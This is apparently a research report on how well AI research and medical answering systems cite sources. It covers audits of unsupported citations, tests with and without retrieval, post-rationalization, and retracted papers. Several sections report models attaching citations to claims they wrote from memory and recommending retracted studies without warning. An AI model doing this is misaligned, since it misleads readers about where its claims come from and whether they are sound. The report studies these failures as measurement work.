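F1 falls when a citation is wrong, missing or redundant, so a score of 50 doesn't mean that half the citations were wrong. OpenScholar's judge also rejected half of the supported claims in Goo and colleagues' test. If it rejected supported sentences in generated answers at the same rate, a perfectly cited answer would have a citation recall of only about 50%.

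The judge is probably more lenient with generated sentences, because OpenScholar with GPT-4o scored 77.1 on PubMedQA, where each question comes from a single paper. It scored 37.5 to 51.5 on the questions that need several papers. PubMedQA answers are also simpler, but the gap suggests that the model often miscites real papers when it has to combine them. For example, an answer might merge a vitamin D trial in children with one in nursing homes and cite only one trial.

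Retrieval improved correctness less than it improved citations. GPT-4o's accuracy on PubMedQA rose from 65.8% to 75.1% with one search, and the full OpenScholar pipeline did no better (74.8%). On SciFact, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.3% with the full pipeline. On QASA, a set of detailed questions about AI papers, GPT-4o's score fell from 21.2 to 18.7 with OpenScholar. But QASA's score measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words can lose points.

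### Comparison with answers by experts

Asai and colleagues also compared OpenScholar with people. Twelve doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine and answered them with citations, spending an average of 56 minutes on each question. They could use ordinary search engines but no language models. Sixteen experts, including the 12 writers, then compared these answers with generated ones, and nobody judged answers to their own questions.

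| System | Experts preferred the system | Tie | Experts preferred the human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no retrieval | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |
| OpenScholar 8B | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |

If each question counts once, OpenScholar 8B won about 55 comparisons against human answers and lost 40, a lead small enough to be chance. The GPT-4o version won about 76 and lost 25, which is much stronger evidence of a real lead. Its main advantage was coverage, where the experts scored it 0.9 points above the human answers on a five-point scale.

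OpenScholar's answers were also 2.0 to 2.4 times as long as the human ones, and raters may prefer longer answers. To test this, the team had GPT-4o shorten OpenScholar's answers to 50 of the questions. The experts preferred the shortened answers to the human ones or called a tie 75% of the time, close to the 76.8% for the full-length answers, so length alone doesn't seem to explain the result. But the experts also rated the shortened answers higher for coverage, at 4.6 versus 4.38, although a summary can't cover more than the original. The ratings evidently depend on something besides coverage, such as how easy an answer is to read or which questions were in the sample.

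The experts' ratings of an answer also depended on which answer it was compared with. Asai and colleagues' figures imply that the human answers counted as useful 84% of the time when compared with GPT-4o's, 63% with OpenScholar 8B's and 58% with those of OpenScholar using GPT-4o. The human answers were the same in every comparison, so the experts probably found them less useful when the other answer was more detailed.

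This test provides little evidence about citations. The experts spent an average of five minutes on each comparison, barely enough time to open ten papers. In a sample of 59 written explanations, 29% mentioned coverage and only 9% mentioned citations. The experts rated 69.7% of GPT-4o's unaided answers as useful, nearly as many as for OpenScholar 8B (72.1%), even though GPT-4o's citations on these questions were very poor, with an F1 of 0.7.

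### Medical answers with web search

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) audited citations in answers to common medical questions. The researchers ran their automatic checker, SourceCheckup, on seven models and 800 questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources didn't support. GPT-4o with web search was among the better systems, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Doctors who independently assessed the results reached similar conclusions.

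The two figures for GPT-4o suggest that its unsupported statements are concentrated in some of its answers. If they were spread at random, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), but slightly more than half of the real answers were. For some questions, the search probably found little of use and the model wrote several statements from memory. If so, it makes more sense to check whether the sources are sufficient before writing than to remove unsupported sentences one at a time.

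A statement that such an audit marks as unsupported may still be true. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the citation directly after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases. A substantial share of the other claims had support in a source cited elsewhere in the same answer, so only the placement of the citation was wrong. Claims with no support in any cited or retrieved page were less factual on average, so missing support is still a useful warning of possible error.

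### Audits of research agents

Research agents search many times and write long reports, so they have more evidence but also more chances to cite it in the wrong sentence. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as agents on general research questions. Software extracted each cited claim and opened the link, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows seven of the models.

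| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Newer models sometimes scored lower than older ones, as Claude Opus 4.6 did against Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 against GPT-5.2. A working link to a relevant page was not a reliable sign that the page supported the claim.

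The share of unsupported claims is probably too high, for two reasons:

- When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. If an agent wrote three sentences from general knowledge and cited a source for the fourth, all four had to match that source.
- The judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of a page when it assessed the topic. Onweller and colleagues don't state whether it saw more when it checked the facts, and a study's results often come much later than that.

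In FACT, an earlier test that Rao and colleagues describe, citation accuracy was 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The systems, questions and scoring rules differed between the tests, and the choice of judge alone can change the measured error rate severalfold.

#### More searching, fewer supported claims

Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of searches and other tool calls an agent could make. With GPT-5.4, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% with 2 calls to 45.9% with 10 and 16.7% with 150. With Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80.0% with 2 calls to 74.4% with 10 and 57.9% with 150. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages.

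They attribute the decline to information overload, which would fit the way too many passages harmed Llama 3.1 8B. Agents may also write more specific claims after more searching, which are harder to confirm from part of a page. The samples also seem to be small. Claude's percentages for 50 and 70 calls fit totals of 49 and 47 claims, which would give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. GPT-5.4's drop is too large to dismiss as sampling error, but the exact shape of Claude's decline is uncertain.

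#### Writing about related research

*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses a task closer to a literature review. Each system received the abstract of a recent paper and had to write that paper's "related work" section, which summarizes earlier research. The main test used 63 papers, mostly in computer science. To keep the comparison fair, every system could search only arXiv and could not use anything published after the paper it was given.

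In the table, citation precision is the share of citations that support at least part of their sentence. Claim coverage is the share of sentences with full support. Key facts are the essential points that a language model extracted from the section the paper's own authors wrote.

| System | Citation precision | Claim coverage | Key facts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScholar-ref with GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 | 94.4% | 89.5% | 30.7% |
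| Search agent with Claude Opus 4 | 70.1% | 76.0% | 30.7% |
| Search agent with o3 | 42.5% | 49.5% | 34.8% |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 39.9% | 13.8% | 39.2% |
| OpenScholar with Llama 4 | 1.0% | 13.8% | 27.8% |

DeepScholar-ref is Patel and colleagues' own pipeline. It searches several times, has a language model discard irrelevant papers and rank the rest, and writes from the papers that remain. The Claude agent found similarly relevant sources, so most of the pipeline's advantage in citations probably comes from filtering, ranking and the way it writes the final text. For comparison, human authors scored about 90% for precision and 85% for coverage in a small sample checked by hand.

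These measures are fairly lenient, because a sentence counts as supported if the evidence is in a source cited one sentence earlier or later, or in the abstract that came with the task. Even so, OpenAI's agent had full support for only about one sentence in seven, although it included more of the key facts than any other system.

OpenScholar's result shows how much its citations depend on retrieval. In this test it had to search arXiv instead of its own collection, and its sources scored only 1.7% for relevance. All the papers it could cite were real, but almost none of them supported the text. The result is weak evidence about OpenScholar in normal use, but a developer who connects the same generator to a poor search tool can't expect the published citation scores.

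Patel and colleagues also gave DeepScholar-ref the important papers that the human authors had cited. Citation precision hardly changed, but the share of key facts in its output rose from 30.7% to 52.8%. Nearly half of the key facts were still missing, even though the system had all of these papers.

#### Health conclusions and the hardest questions

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared generated conclusions with Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on a medical question by strict methods. Between 94% and 100% of the conclusions contained at least one fact that the review didn't support. These percentages make the conclusions look worse than they are, because one unsupported fact is enough for a conclusion to be counted. The reviews supported 60.9% of the facts from OpenAI's o3-deep-research. At that rate, if the errors were spread at random, 98%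 of conclusions with eight facts would contain an unsupported one.

Some of the extra facts may also be true and come from other studies. Contradictions are more serious, and 55% to 75% of the research agents' conclusions contained at least one. An agent asked about vitamin D might report the effect size correctly but then say the effect was the same in children and adults, although the review had found a difference.

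Search access also helps only if the agent uses it. Jeong found that agents tended to stop using their tools on the hardest open biomedical questions, and that blocking the tools altogether barely changed the score of the model most prone to this. Logging the searches for each answer would reveal the problem, since an answer written without searching is ungrounded even if it contains references.

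### Medical tests with and without retrieval

Running the same model with and without retrieval separates the effect of retrieval from that of the model, which audits of finished answers can't do. In medicine, some of these comparisons found that retrieval helped, and others found that it made answers worse.

#### A radiology test in which hallucinations disappeared

Wada, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*, tested Llama 3.2 11B, a model small enough to run inside a hospital. They used 100 artificial cases they had written about contrast agents, the iodine-based fluids that make blood vessels and organs visible on a CT scan. A radiologist found hallucinations in 8% of the model's answers without retrieval, and in none when the model was given passages from a knowledge base built for this subject.

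Some of the corrected errors could have harmed patients. For a three-year-old weighing 15 kg, the model had suggested a total dose of 5 to 10 mL. With retrieval, it calculated 22.5 to 30 mL from the child's weight. The radiologist saw a marked improvement in 54 of the 100 cases and a minor one in another 33.

Zero hallucinations out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Wada and colleagues also point out that "zero hallucinations" means the answers contained no clinically dangerous misinformation, not that they were perfect. The radiologist ranked the model with retrieval slightly below GPT-4o mini, which had no retrieval. None of the three commercial models in the test hallucinated, so retrieval couldn't have improved their score on this measure.

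#### An antibiotics test in which accuracy fell

*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, by Rewthamrongsris and colleagues, compares three commercial models, with and without retrieval, on the use of antibiotics to prevent a dangerous heart infection. Summarizing the study in *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that with retrieval, accuracy stayed about the same for one model and fell for the other two. Mourão and Juliasse (2026), in the letter *Re: Evaluating RAG-LLMs for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, identify those two as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and note that retrieval brought no significant improvement overall.

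Mourão and Juliasse stress that such results reflect the combination of instructions, retrieval settings and model settings. In the antibiotics study, the same instructions affected different models in different ways. A drop in accuracy is therefore evidence against the combination tested, and a different prompt or search might have reversed it.

#### Why the results differ

A strong model has less to gain from retrieval and more to lose. Suppose a model answers a share a of questions correctly without retrieval. Retrieval then corrects a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share b of its right ones:

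change in accuracy = (1 − a)·f − a·b

If retrieval corrects 40% of a model's wrong answers (f) and spoils 5% of its right ones (b), a model that starts at 60% accuracy gains 13 percentage points. At the same rates, a model that starts at 95% loses almost 3 points. The break-even point is a starting accuracy of f/(f + b), or 89%. In the radiology test, the model was weak, and the radiologist ranked its unaided answers last in 86% of cases. The antibiotics test used much stronger models on a narrow subject that their training may already have covered well.

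The collection being searched also matters. Wada and colleagues built theirs around the questions the model had to answer. By contrast, in *Benchmarking retrieval-augmented large language models in biomedical NLP*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested models on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, using retrievers that could search only MedMCQA's own training examples, not PubMed or a textbook. The table shows each model's score without retrieval and its best score from three retrievers.

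| Model | No retrieval | Best of three retrievers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 41.5 | 40.4 |
| MedLLaMA 13B | 46.5 | 37.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.9 | 37.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 66.2 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20.9 | 28.4 |

Four of the five models did worse, and the strongest declined the most. Li and colleagues suspect that the collection was too narrow. An exam question about one drug rarely contains the answer to a question about another, so the retrieved examples were mostly distractors. On other tasks in the study, such as extracting drug side effects from text, labeled examples often helped a lot because they showed the model what kind of output to produce.

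A collection can also overlap too much with the test questions. Yuan and colleagues retrieved similar past cases to help models locate where in the brain a seizure had started. Looking up the most similar case, with no language model, scored 55.7. The score fell to 50.4 when cases with identical descriptions could no longer appear in both the collection and the test set. Part of any apparent benefit from retrieval may therefore come from finding near-copies of the test questions, which won't exist for a real user's question.

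The results also depend on what each study measured. Wada and colleagues counted dangerous misinformation, while the antibiotics study measured accuracy. Retrieval could remove an invented dose but leave the answer incomplete, which would reduce dangerous misinformation but might not improve accuracy.

Builders can estimate f and b for their own systems by running the same questions with and without retrieval, then counting the answers that retrieval corrects and the answers it spoils. If accuracy rises from 80% to 82% on 200 questions, retrieval may have corrected 4 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 24 and spoiled 20. In the second case, the 20 spoiled answers are worth reading one by one, because a better filter or a stricter prompt might prevent many of those errors.

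## When the cited source is not the one the model used

Even a citation that passes a support check may not show where the claim came from. If the model wrote the sentence from memory and then attached a supporting passage, the answer looks the same as if the model had taken the claim from that passage.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the term post-rationalization for cases where a model answers first and finds a source afterwards. The paper calls a citation correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful if the passage also influenced the claim. Even a good support check tests only whether a citation is correct.

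Influence is harder to observe, but experiments can test its effects. Changing the relevant fact in the cited passage should change the claim, unless the model switches to other evidence. If irrelevant text is added to the prompt and the answer stays the same, the citation should not change.

### Whether it matters how the model found the source

A model can cite papers that support its answer without having based the answer on them, though readers may assume it did. For example, a model that learned in training that vitamin D prevents colds can cite only the favorable trials, and a reader who opens them won't see that the model chose them because they support its answer. The answer may also stay the same after someone adds a larger trial with the opposite result to the collection.

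People also answer from memory and look up the source afterwards, and a doctor who does this hasn't misled anyone. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes sources that corroborate an output from sources that contributed to it. Someone who only wants to know whether a trial lasted a year needs corroboration, and any passage that gives the length will do. But Worledge and colleagues point out that a corroborating source does little to explain why the model produced the output, so it is of limited help in correcting the model when the output is wrong.

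The reply seems right for a single finding that the reader checks. It is much weaker for a conclusion about a literature with mixed findings, where the choice of sources is part of the argument, and for anyone who has to maintain the system. It is still unknown how much unfaithful citations mislead readers in practice. In the published version of their study, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call for user studies to find out.

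### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. It received five Wikipedia passages for each of 1,444 general questions. Command R+ marks the exact words that each citation covers, usually about four tokens, and the test uses those words:

1. The model answers a question. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it names Carl Weathers and cites passages 1 and 2.
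2. The team adds the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of another passage, in this case one about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answers the same question again with the altered passage in its prompt.
4. If it now cites the Nixon passage for the actor's name, the team counts this as post-rationalization.

It did cite the Nixon passage. The table gives the overall results for three kinds of altered passage.

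| Passage that received the words | Model cited it for the same statement |
|---|---|
| Unrelated passage from another question | 116 of 936 (12%) |
| Passage the model had rated relevant but not cited | 273 of 476 (57%) |
| Passage the model had cited for a different statement | 290 of 525 (55%) |

Wallat and colleagues summarize this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, which is more than their test shows. The 57% is the share of planted passages that the model cited, not the share of its ordinary citations that were post-rationalized. Command R+ cites three passages per statement on average, and in the *Rocky* example it kept passages 1 and 2 and added the Nixon passage. A model that cites this many passages will cite many planted ones even if its original citations were faithful. The team also discarded the cases in which the original statement didn't reappear. If those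 count as cases where the planting failed, the share falls to 39%.

The planted words might also have turned the altered passage into a real source for the answer. To check, the team gave the model only the altered passage, and it reproduced the statement in 14% to 21% of cases. Given the passages it had originally cited, it did so in roughly 30% to 40%. Most altered passages evidently didn't contain the answer. But the rate for the original passages is strangely low, which could mean either that some of those citations were also unfaithful or that the model's wording varies a lot between prompts.

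### The missing control

Any change to a prompt can shift citations, whatever the added words are. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore compared each altered prompt with the same prompt minus the planted words:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could not cite the altered passage in addition to its original source. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the phrase "Heath Ledger plays the" was added to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

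The control mattered most when the team planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. With the planted words, the model cited these passages somewhere in the new answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without them, the rate was 100%, because the team had selected the passages from the answer's citations. The attributable rate was therefore negative, between −10 and −21 percentage points, although the raw rate alone would suggest rampant post-rationalization. A stricter count, which included only citations for the same sentence, showed an effect of 11 to 20 points, but three of the four question sets had too few questions for a reliable estimate.

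The main variant plants the words in a passage that the model received but didn't cite. Here the control is zero by design. Removing the words restores the original prompt exactly, and the model, which always chose the most probable token, then repeats its original answer. The raw rates can stand:

| Question set | Text | Citations that moved | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
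| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4% to 17.8% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2% to 12.0% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8% to 18.2% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8% to 3.9% |

These figures are far below 57%. The control can't explain the difference because it subtracted nothing, so the rule of one citation per sentence and the change of model are more likely explanations.

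Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions. A safer conclusion is that a crude edit can move up to one citation in seven. The model may well have taken Ledger's name from the right article and then chosen a citation by matching words, in which case the answer was grounded even though the citation was poorly chosen. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the model could have cited the altered passage simply because it was instructed to answer from the passages. In a text about the Joker, "Heath Ledger plays the" comes close to supporting the sentence. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation applies.

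None of this text came from scientific papers. The rate on web pages was less than a third of the lowest Wikipedia rate, so the rate could be quite different on clinical trials or with a larger model.

### Rewarding correct answers doesn't help

Khan and Bhuyan also tested Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning. The training rewards each agent when its final answer matches a reference answer. R-Search's training also rewards steps in its search, but none of the training rewards citing the right passage.

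Citations didn't become more faithful. The rates for Search-R1 and ReSearch differed from the original model's by −1.6 to +4.3 points, and all of these differences could be due to chance. R-Search's rate was higher on all four question sets, but only the difference on RAGTruth (5.9% versus 2.9%) was statistically significant.

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, so it would probably have detected a halving of a 14% rate but could have missed a reduction of a quarter. The agents also had to work from five fixed passages, without searching. This kept the comparison fair, but agents might cite differently when they find the evidence themselves.

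### Changing the fact instead

Planting words tests the citation, but not where the claim came from. To test that, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (*Cited but Unused*, 2026) replaced a number, usually a year, everywhere in the passages and asked the question again. A model that gives the new number has followed the passages, and one that repeats the old number has relied on memory.

Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of classifiable claims came from memory. Within the Qwen family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still had a citation, although the passages now gave a different number.

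The result depends heavily on how the passages are edited. The team first changed the text but left the original year visible in some titles, and the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was 18.7%. Correcting the titles lowered it to 8.2%. Shifting years by only two to five gave 4.6%, while shifting them by 120 to 200 gave 16.3%. The small shifts are the better measure, because a model is hardly at fault for rejecting an implausible date, such as one that puts the iPhone in the Victorian era.

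For scientific papers and recent large models, the evidence is indirect. Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ten papers for each of 47 questions. Of the papers cited, the organizers had marked 90% of GPT-5.5's and 100% of Claude's as relevant. But a language model judge found support in the cited papers for only 42% of GPT-5.5's claims and 53% of Claude's. When the judge could use all ten papers, it found support for 56% and 55%.

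Michaels and Johnson infer that the models picked the right papers and then answered mostly from memory. That is plausible, since a claim that none of the papers supports must have come from somewhere else. But some of these claims may be misreadings or loose summaries of the papers, and the study relied on a single judge whose decisions nobody had compared with human labels.

### How a model decides to cite

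van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference between an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop. If copying one component's values makes the bracket more likely, that component contributes to the decision to cite.

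Several components together control the decision to cite. An early layer marks "Uganda" in the document, and the model carries this mark over to "Uganda" in the question. Components in the middle layers pass the signal on, and later ones raise the probability of the bracket. Disrupting one of the middle components removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but restoring a single component typically recovered only 10% to 30%, so several conditions apparently have to hold at once.

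The position where the model writes the answer, "Kampala", was not among those that most affected the decision to cite. van Dort and Heuss take this as a sign that the decision relies on matching names and may run in parallel with producing the answer. They didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so this separation is a hypothesis. They also studied whether the model cites a single document, not how it chooses among ten. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so names were an easy way to tell them from the relevant ones. In a literature search on vitamin D, nearly every passage mentions the vitamin, so a model that relied on names alone would struggle to tell which passages are relevant.

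Strengthening the components by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, and weakening a more strictly selected set of them by 40% removed 9 of 13 spurious ones. These adjustments change how often a model cites, but don't necessarily make its citations faithful.

Presentation also influences which source a model cites. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) studied a GPT-5.4 search agent that had found two web pages supporting the same fact. Rewriting one page with headings and lists instead of continuous prose led the agent to cite it about 0.5 more times per answer, without increasing the total number of citations. A model might similarly cite a well-organized abstract more often than a dense results section.

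### Removing the cited passage

A builder can run a simpler test on any system: remove the cited passage and see whether the claim survives. *The Deterministic Horizon* expresses the idea as a score:

score = P(claim | passage present) − P(claim | passage removed)

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) applies this to each passage separately. The probabilities have to come from repeated runs, because answers vary even when nothing changes. In Selvam and Ghosh's study, 15% of decisions about whether to cite a page flipped when the agent answered again from an identical prompt. A workable version has four steps:

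1. Take about 50 cited claims from answers to real questions, and save the full prompts.
2. Run each prompt ten times unchanged, with the settings that users get, and count how often the claim appears. Different wording is fine, but the population, dose and direction of the effect must match.
3. Delete the cited passage, keep the numbers of the others as they were, and run the prompt ten more times.
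4. As a control, put the passage back, delete an uncited one that doesn't support the claim, and run the prompt another ten times.

Suppose the claim that 25 µg of vitamin D a day reduced infections appears in nine of ten unchanged runs, nine of ten control runs, and two of ten runs without the cited passage. The score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the claim depends on that passage. If the claim instead appears in eight of the ten runs without the passage, it survives the passage's removal, because the score is only 0.1 and a difference that small could easily be due to chance in so few runs.

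A claim that survives the removal of its cited passage may be supported by another passage, so the next step is to delete every passage that supports it. If the claim still survives, the model can produce it from memory, but this doesn't prove that it did so the first time. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce without any passages, yet when given an altered passage, the model followed it on 191 of them. They also tried to tell whether a claim came from memory or from the passages by measuring the effect of removing single passages, but they were right only 54% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

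The scores are therefore more useful for comparing prompts or models across many claims than for judging one citation. For a claim with a number in it, a more informative test is to change the number in every passage and title, for example from 25 µg to 30 µg, and see which dose the answer reports. Claims that still appear with the old dose are worth listing separately, because correcting the paper in the collection may not correct the answer.

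## When the retrieved papers are wrong, retracted or in conflict

A system can find a relevant paper, summarize it accurately and cite it correctly, and still mislead the reader because the paper is outdated or wrong. Reranking and support checks don't catch this, because neither tests whether the paper is right. On vitamin D, for example, three successive analyses of the trials led to different conclusions.

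### Three answers to the vitamin D question

Each analysis pooled randomized trials and reported an odds ratio. The odds of infection are the number of people who got infected divided by the number who didn't. The odds ratio is the odds with vitamin D divided by the odds with a placebo. A ratio below 1 favors vitamin D. If the 95% confidence interval includes 1, the result is usually called not statistically significant.

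*Vitamin D supplementation to prevent acute respiratory tract infections* (Martineau, Jolliffe and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2017) concluded that supplements were safe and protected against infection. An update, *Vitamin D supplementation to prevent acute respiratory infections* (*The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology*, 2021), still found protection but called the reduction in risk small. *Vitamin D supplementation to prevent acute respiratory infections* (Jolliffe, Camargo and colleagues, same journal, 2025) found no statistically significant protection.

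| Year | Trials | Participants | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Fewer people infected per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 25 | 10,933 | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.96) | 3.2 |
| 2021 | 37 | 46,166 | 0.92 (0.86 to 0.99) | 2.1 |
| 2025 | 40 | 61,589 | 0.94 (0.88 to 1.00) | 1.5 |

The last column converts each odds ratio into a number of people, assuming that half of those on a placebo catch an infection. In the 2025 analysis, 49.6% of the placebo group did.

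A quick calculation shows whether an odds ratio and its interval fit together:

z = ln(odds ratio) ÷ [(ln(upper limit) − ln(lower limit)) / 3.92]

For 2025, z is −0.062/0.0326 = −1.90, so the p-value is 0.057, as Jolliffe and colleagues report. The same calculation gives about 0.02 for 2021 and 0.003 for 2017.

The evidence shifted only slightly. The three intervals overlap, and the best estimate fell from about three fewer infected people per 100 to between one and two. So it would also be misleading to answer that the latest analysis proved vitamin D useless. In Jolliffe and colleagues' main model, which lets the true effect vary between trials, the result was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. It was significant in a simpler model that assumes the same effect in every trial, with an odds ratio of 0.96 and a p-value of 0.047.

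A system that retrieved only the 2017 analysis would probably answer that vitamin D prevents respiratory infections, and that very deficient people benefit most. In that analysis, Martineau and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.30 for people with blood levels below 25 nmol/liter who took daily or weekly doses. Every sentence of the answer would have a real citation that fully supports it. But the 2021 analysis found no significant effect in any group defined by blood level, and the 2025 analysis found an odds ratio of 0.98 (0.80 to 1.20) for the most deficient group. These later figures include people who took large monthly doses, so they don't directly contradict the 0.30, but a reader should know about them.

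Retrieving the newest paper doesn't guarantee a balanced answer either, because the generator receives only passages. One passage from the 2025 paper might report a significant benefit in trials of daily doses (0.84, 0.73 to 0.97). A later passage, reporting that the effect didn't differ significantly between dosing schedules, may rank below the cut-off.

### Why older papers have an advantage

Neither version of OpenScholar's stored collection is recent enough to include the 2025 analysis as published. Later reviews also repeat the 2017 result. *Role of Vitamin D in Preventing and Treating Selected Extraskeletal Diseases*, a review of reviews, repeats its odds ratio and adds that 33 people would have to take vitamin D to prevent one from having an infection, or 8 among the very deficient. A system that retrieves both the 2017 paper and this review may treat them as two sources that agree,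 although the review only repeats the 2017 result.

Citation counts increase this advantage. Papers collect citations over time, so a raw count partly measures age. If all three analyses gained 200 citations a year, by December 2026 they would have about 1,960, 1,140 and 360. The OpenScholar adaptation described earlier divides each count by the highest and adds the result to the paper's relevance score, so the 2017 paper would gain 1.00, the 2021 paper 0.58 and the 2025 paper 0.18. In Asai and colleagues' full pipeline, a new paper can face this disadvantage twice, because the Semantic Scholar search also selects by citation count.

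Dividing citations by the paper's age would remove the difference in this example. For papers less than a year old, the rate is too uncertain to be useful, so it is safer to leave citations out of the score. A paper also keeps its citations after it turns out to be wrong. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, describe a study of soy labels and taste that a journal retracted in April 2017. Of its 94 citations, 19 came after the retraction. When McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on the subject, it recommended this study as the most relevant and didn't mention the retraction.

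### Retracted papers

Journals retract, or withdraw, published papers, usually because of serious errors or misconduct. Unlike the fabricated references in published papers, a retracted paper exists, so looking up its title won't reveal the problem.

Two tests from mid-2025 counted how often AI tools used retracted papers without a warning. For MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), journalists asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) used keywords to ask nine free tools for overviews of the topics of 15 retracted papers. The table shows the counts.

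| Tool | Questions based on the papers (21) | Topic overviews (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 18 | 6 |
| Ai2 Scholar QA | 17 | Not tested |
| Perplexity | 11 | 6 |
| Elicit | 5 | Not tested |
| SciSpace | Not tested | 8 |
| ScienceOS | Not tested | 6 |
| Claude | Not tested | 6 |
| ChatGPT 5 | Not tested | 3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | Not tested | 2 |

Rates were higher in the first test partly because its questions pointed towards the retracted papers. In the second, a tool also got credit if it failed to find the paper, so a low number doesn't prove that the tool screens well. With 15 papers, the difference between three and six could easily be due to chance.

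A chatbot that rarely cites retracted papers may be failing to find papers at all. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, gave three chatbots the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o used retracted papers in 74 answers and mentioned the retraction in just over 60% of those. Grok 3 used them in 69 and mentioned it in 46%. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, but it made up references in 82 of its answers.

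#### Why the index doesn't notice

An index stores each paper as it was when the system processed it. If the system indexes a trial in January and the journal retracts it in June, the stored passage and its vector stay the same, and the reranker scores the passage as highly as before. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that outdated copies may explain why specialized research tools did worse than general chatbots in their study, since several of the specialized tools rely on databases that don't regularly synchronize with sources such as PubMed, but they couldn't confirm the cause.

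The generator's memory is a poor substitute for an up-to-date index. Thelwall (2025) describes a test in which ChatGPT 4o-mini assessed 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers. It assessed each paper 30 times, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned the problems, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*.

The models might have had information about the retractions but left it out of their answers. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested this by asking three open models, without web access, whether 161 widely discussed papers had been retracted. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models wrongly answered that the paper had not been retracted. When they did identify a retraction,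 they often gave the wrong reasons for it.

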